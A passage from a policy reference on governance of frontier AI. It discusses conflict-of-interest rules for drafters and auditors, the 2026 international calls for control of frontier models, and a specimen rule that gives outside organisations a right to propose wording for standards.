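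This suggests a middle course in which developers supply evidence and independent people write the text. Before the UN created its scientific panel on AI, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed such an arrangement for the panel's reports in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the main report. Current employees of industry or a government, and people earning significant consulting fees from them, could not join, but former employees could. A separate council of large and small AI companies would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on its working draft. The council could add footnotes to the report by unanimous agreement. Civil society would have a council with the same rights.

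Morse and colleagues would still allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20, or at most a fifth of the seats. Those experts could correct technical mistakes early. The UN relied on disclosure for its panel instead of adopting the ban.

The EU code of practice came close to this model, since its chairs could not have financial interests and developers met them separately. But the minutes from those meetings are missing. The model also needs minutes, because nobody else can challenge what a developer said if only the drafters know it. Developers could also supply only the evidence that suits them. For audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Drafters could do the same with a developer that says 20 days is impossible but will not show them its release schedule.

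Experience in aviation supports keeping the final decision outside the company. Boeing employees used to certify parts of the company's aircraft on the US regulator's behalf. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of them reported undue pressure from managers. They had the necessary knowledge, but their employer controlled their careers. The middle course would have let them contribute that knowledge without having to decide against their employer. It suits AI better than fully excluding company experts, as long as rule-makers can compel companies to provide information. Without that power, developers could bargain for a share of the drafting in return for their information.

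### An auditor who proposes the sample clause

Suppose an auditor that charges $20,000 a day for testing proposes the sample clause. Its main client releases three models a year. If the clause lengthened each test from 10 to 20 days, the auditor's income from this client would rise from $600,000 a year (3 tests × 10 days × $20,000) to $1.2 million.

**Disclosure and recusal.** Under the ozone panel's rules, a committee member from the audit firm would have to declare the job and any shares in the firm. The rules might not cover the extra $600,000, because they exclude future interests that do not yet exist. A contract already under negotiation would probably count, but the hope of more work after the clause passes might not. An AI body could close this gap by asking members to estimate how much each proposal would earn or cost their employer. An auditor recused by the other members could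 still explain what testers find in the second ten days.

Balance limits would let auditors hold at most four seats on the committee of 12. The proposer could vote for its own clause, but auditors would need at least four votes from other groups to pass it. The committee would also have to treat auditors as a separate category, because counting them as general-interest members could let them take seats meant for people with nothing to sell.

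**Outsider control.** On a board like the PCAOB, no member could work for the audit firm, and three of the five would have no background in the profession. The auditor could submit its wording and data like anyone else. The board might accept the argument for a 20-day period but write its own clause, perhaps with a shorter period for simpler models.

If the auditor earned $4 million a year from other work and its annual fees from this client rose from $600,000 to $1.2 million, the client's share of its revenue would rise from 13% to 23%. That is well above the 15% limit on revenue from one client that is common elsewhere. The auditor's own clause would make the auditor less independent, so it would have to find more clients, share the work with another firm or get its fees from someone other than the developer.

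**Exclusion.** The EU's scientific panel would not automatically exclude the auditor for selling audits, since an auditor is not a provider of AI. Its contract with a developer would be a much bigger obstacle. A stricter rule, like the tobacco guidelines extended to auditors, would forbid officials to accept the clause from the firm. Officials could still require the firm to hand over its testing records and, if those records supported the longer period, write the 20 days into their own draft.

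## Designing a drafting right for a new frontier AI body

More than 20 political leaders have asked states to consider creating an international institution for frontier AI. Its founders could write a drafting right into its rules from the start.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN in New York on 21 September 2026. Its 22 signatories come from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

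The Call asks companies to test models before deployment, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models reach certain capability levels. It does not define those levels or commit anyone to creating the institution.

Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities (News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). Stubb personally prefers a similar agency within the UN, but he left the form open because some governments have reservations about the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

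The Call gives outside experts one role, as "qualified evaluators" to whom companies should give enough access to assess a model's risks. It does not specify who would draft the institution's standards, so governments have neither promised outsiders a part in the drafting nor ruled it out.

### What later talks offered outside experts

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call and encouraged experts from developers and AI safety institutes to engage with the UN's scientific panel (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)), which does not write rules.

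The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which governments and companies signed in Paris on 9 November, came closer to giving researchers a drafting role. It commits "policy makers, researchers and developers" to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, but it has no procedure for choosing the researchers or for submitting wording. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but that the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

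Two government copies of the declaration differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Dutch copy, dated a day later, omits them and adds "verification" to a list of urgent subjects. Neither copy shows who asked for the extra word. This hardly matters in a declaration, but companies and courts might want to know who asked for a change to a binding standard.

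The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent expected the talks to cover good practice in testing models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He later said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement recorded this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither report mentions a role for outside experts, and without a public draft those experts have no wording to comment on.

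Preparations for the AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 are more open. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*). Company leaders and researchers attended an official preparatory event in Bengaluru, where participants discussed data sharing, energy use and access to computing (Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties*).

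But Switzerland is mainly inviting ministers to the summit itself, and Rösti wants minimal regulation. Members of all six Swiss parliamentary groups have asked the government to focus the summit on global risks and work towards verifiable results (Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*). Nothing reported so far gives outsiders a right to propose text at the summit.

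### Existing wording for each part of the right

Founders of an AI body could draw on existing texts. *UNFCITC Draft Treaty Language on Stakeholder Participation* (2026), drafted in August 2026 by the Global Initiative for Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (GI-ESCR), a human rights organisation, contains two options for the planned UN tax convention. GI-ESCR prefers the full option and offers the compact one as a fallback that it thinks states would accept more easily. ABILA wrote its 2025 proposal for the negotiation of a single treaty, on crimes against humanity. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 is in force in more than 40 countries, mostly in Europe and Central Asia. It gives the public rights to environmental information, to a say in decisions and to go to court.

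| Part of the right | GI-ESCR, full option | GI-ESCR, compact option | ABILA | Aarhus Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Any qualified body, unless a third of the states present object | Left to the rules of procedure | Organisations and individuals; states may object, and the committee decides | Any qualified non-governmental organisation, unless a third of the states present object |
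| Subjects | Implementation, review and development of the convention | The convention and its protocols | The treaty under negotiation | Environmental matters under the convention |
| Form | Information, recommendations and proposals | Information and recommendations | Written and oral statements | Comments on national draft rules |
| State co-sponsor | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only member states may propose treaty amendments |
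| Deadline for tabling | None | None | None, but all delegates receive the statements | None for outsiders' wording |
| Duty to give reasons | None for rejecting a proposal | None | Only for objecting to an applicant | For refusing information and for decisions on individual projects |
| Secret information | Public summaries of closed meetings | Access to non-confidential documents only | Not mentioned | Authorities release whatever they can separate from the secret parts |
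| Appeal | None | None | None | National courts and a compliance committee |
| Loss of status | Left to the rules of procedure | Left to the rules of procedure | Approval lasts for the whole negotiation | No express rule |

The Aarhus rule and the full tax option count only the states present, so the number of objections needed to keep an applicant out depends on attendance. In a body of 40 states, 14 would have to object if all of them attended, but eight would be enough if only 24 attended.

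ABILA would require written reasons for each objection, but only other states and members of the UN's specialised agencies could ask to see them, so a rejected applicant might never learn why it was rejected.

An important difference between the two tax options is that the full option lets organisations submit "proposals", while the compact option lets them submit only information and recommendations. An organisation could put draft wording into a recommendation, but the body could treat it as general advice more easily than it could a proposal. A government that accepted the compact option as a harmless simplification would be removing the drafting right.

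Whether to admit companies is another difficulty. GI-ESCR deliberately did not name the private sector, because it did not want to give companies an express right before conflict-of-interest rules exist. Yet its full option would allow states to admit "any body or organization" with the right qualifications, and a frontier developer clearly knows about frontier AI. An AI body should decide this openly before any company applies.

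The Aarhus Convention's most useful contribution is its compliance committee. The nine members serve as individuals. Governments and environmental organisations may nominate candidates, and the member states elect them. Anyone may complain to the committee that a country is breaking the convention, and most of its cases have started this way. The committee cannot rewrite the treaty, but its findings influence how governments understand their duties. Environmental organisations therefore have some influence over who interprets the rules, although they cannot vote on the rules themselves.

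None of the four texts requires a body to discuss an outsider's proposed wording by a deadline or to explain why it rejected the wording. The founders could borrow both requirements from the electricity body NERC, whose standards committee must explain a rejection in writing.

### A specimen rule

The following rule is this reference's own illustration. No government or organisation has proposed it.

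1. A non-state organisation may apply for drafting status if it has developed, tested or studied frontier AI for at least two years. It must publish its owners, main funders and main clients. The secretariat admits it unless one-third of all member states object within 30 days. Objections must contain reasons, which the applicant receives.
2. The organisation may propose wording for any standard that the body has the power to adopt. It may not propose changes to the body's budget, membership or appointments.
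3. A proposal contains the exact wording, up to 1,500 words of reasons and an estimate of what the organisation would gain or lose. An organisation may sign one proposal per meeting.
4. The standards committee meets every three months. It must discuss a proposal that arrives at least 30 days before a meeting if a member state co-sponsors it. It must also do so if three organisations sign the proposal and at least one of them neither develops models nor sells evaluations.
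5. Within 90 days of the meeting, the committee adopts, changes or rejects the wording and publishes reasons that respond to the main evidence. Only member states vote.
6. The secretariat publishes the proposed wording. Evidence that could help an attacker or reveal a trade secret goes into a closed annex, which reviewers with security clearance examine. The organisation publishes a summary of the annex.
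7. An organisation may appeal if the body rejects its application, does not discuss its proposal in time or gives inadequate reasons. Member states and organisations with drafting status nominate candidates for the appeal panel, and member states elect the panel. The panel may order the body to repeat a step but may not change a standard.
8. After a hearing, the panel may withdraw drafting status from an organisation that made a false declaration or leaked a closed annex. Criticism of a government or company is not a reason to withdraw status.

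Paragraph 4 is a compromise on co-sponsorship. If every proposal needed a state co-sponsor, organisations that no government was willing to support would have no drafting right in practice. But without any such requirement, the committee would have to discuss anything that a single organisation sent.

The procedure can take about seven months. A proposal that misses the 30-day limit by one day waits about four months for the next possible meeting, and the committee then has three months to decide. Most international standards take much longer, but developers could release several models in seven months.

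### The sample clause under the specimen rule

An evaluators' association, a safety organisation and a university laboratory propose the sample clause. The university laboratory satisfies the condition in paragraph 4, so the three do not need a state. The association declares that its members would earn more from longer tests.

Their evidence comes from invented records of past evaluations, in which testers found 25 serious flaws, eight of them after the tenth day and three after the fifteenth. Two of the flaws could help someone make a biological weapon. The details go into the closed annex, and the public summary gives the number of flaws and when testers found them.

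A developers' association and a co-sponsoring member state propose 10 days and an exception for minor updates. The committee discusses both texts at the same meeting and adopts 15 working days with the exception. Under paragraph 5, it must explain why it accepts a period in which testers would have missed 3 of the 25 flaws. It might answer that the three flaws were easy to fix after release, or that longer delays would leave users without security improvements.

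If the committee ignored the three flaws, the evaluators could appeal, and the panel could order the committee to give proper reasons. The evaluators could not appeal merely because they preferred 20 days. They end up with less time than they asked for, but they can return with new evidence, and everyone can see which side asked for what.

### Objections and replies

Voters did not choose the organisations that would use the right, and many safety organisations answer to donors rather than members. Under the specimen rule, member states still decide every standard, and unelected groups can already petition US agencies for rules without being seen as replacing Congress. But the first wording often influences the final text, and organisations from a few rich countries could fill the agenda with their own concerns. These problems are a good reason not to give the organisations votes, which the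 International Labour Organization gives to employers and workers, who have a clearer claim to represent somebody. The same problems are a weaker reason to refuse to read and answer the organisations' proposals, especially when companies can already take theirs to officials in private.

The number of submissions could be a practical problem. According to ABILA, 214 stakeholders without consultative status were approved for the UN's cybercrime negotiations. If each sent one proposal per meeting and an official spent three hours on every proposal, the work would take 642 hours, or about 80 eight-hour days. Under paragraphs 3 and 4, the same 214 organisations could force discussion of at most 71 proposals without a state's help, which would take 213 hours, or about 27 days. ABILA also recommends joint statements and notes that other conferences have used word limits. AI models can now write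 a plausible proposal in minutes, so the limit on signatures would probably help more than a word limit.

Rich organisations would still have the advantages they have on standards committees, and they could also fund smaller groups that agree with them. The funding declarations would expose some of this, but they would not give a small organisation in Nairobi the staff to write its own proposal. ABILA identifies visa refusals and a lack of interpretation as further obstacles, besides the usual lack of money. The body would need a budget for travel, translation and technical help, and wealthy members would have to pay for it. Excluding companies would not solve the problem, because a developer could ask a trade association or its own government to submit the same text.

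States may also refuse to join a body that gives outsiders these rights. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reports. He objects to the body itself, so dropping the drafting right would probably not win him over. But the right could affect whether a hesitant government that otherwise supports the body decides to join. The founders could put one sentence in the treaty that guarantees outsiders the right to submit proposals and have them answered, and leave the details to rules of procedure, which are easier to change. They would have to avoid adopting the compact tax option just to save time.

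Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, warns that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws now, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Governments can do both, but a drafting right in a future body won't help with models released before that body exists.

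The last objection, that AI rules depend on secrets and so cannot be drafted openly, is weak for most rules, because the wording of a rule is usually much less dangerous than the evidence for it. Some test results could help an attacker, and governments in the Paris talks agreed to publish only "non-sensitive" findings from evaluations. But a criminal learns nothing useful from a rule that sets a 20-day minimum. Rules on protecting models against theft are harder to draft openly, because a detailed requirement may reveal where current protection is weak. The body might have to keep part of such a standard secret.

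A closed annex also makes it easier to hide a bad argument. A developer could claim that 20 days would endanger its security and put all its evidence in the annex, where critics cannot read it. The reviewers should check which material is sensitive and publish the rest, as authorities must do with environmental information under the Aarhus Convention. If a developer will not show its evidence to the reviewers, the committee should decide without relying on that evidence.
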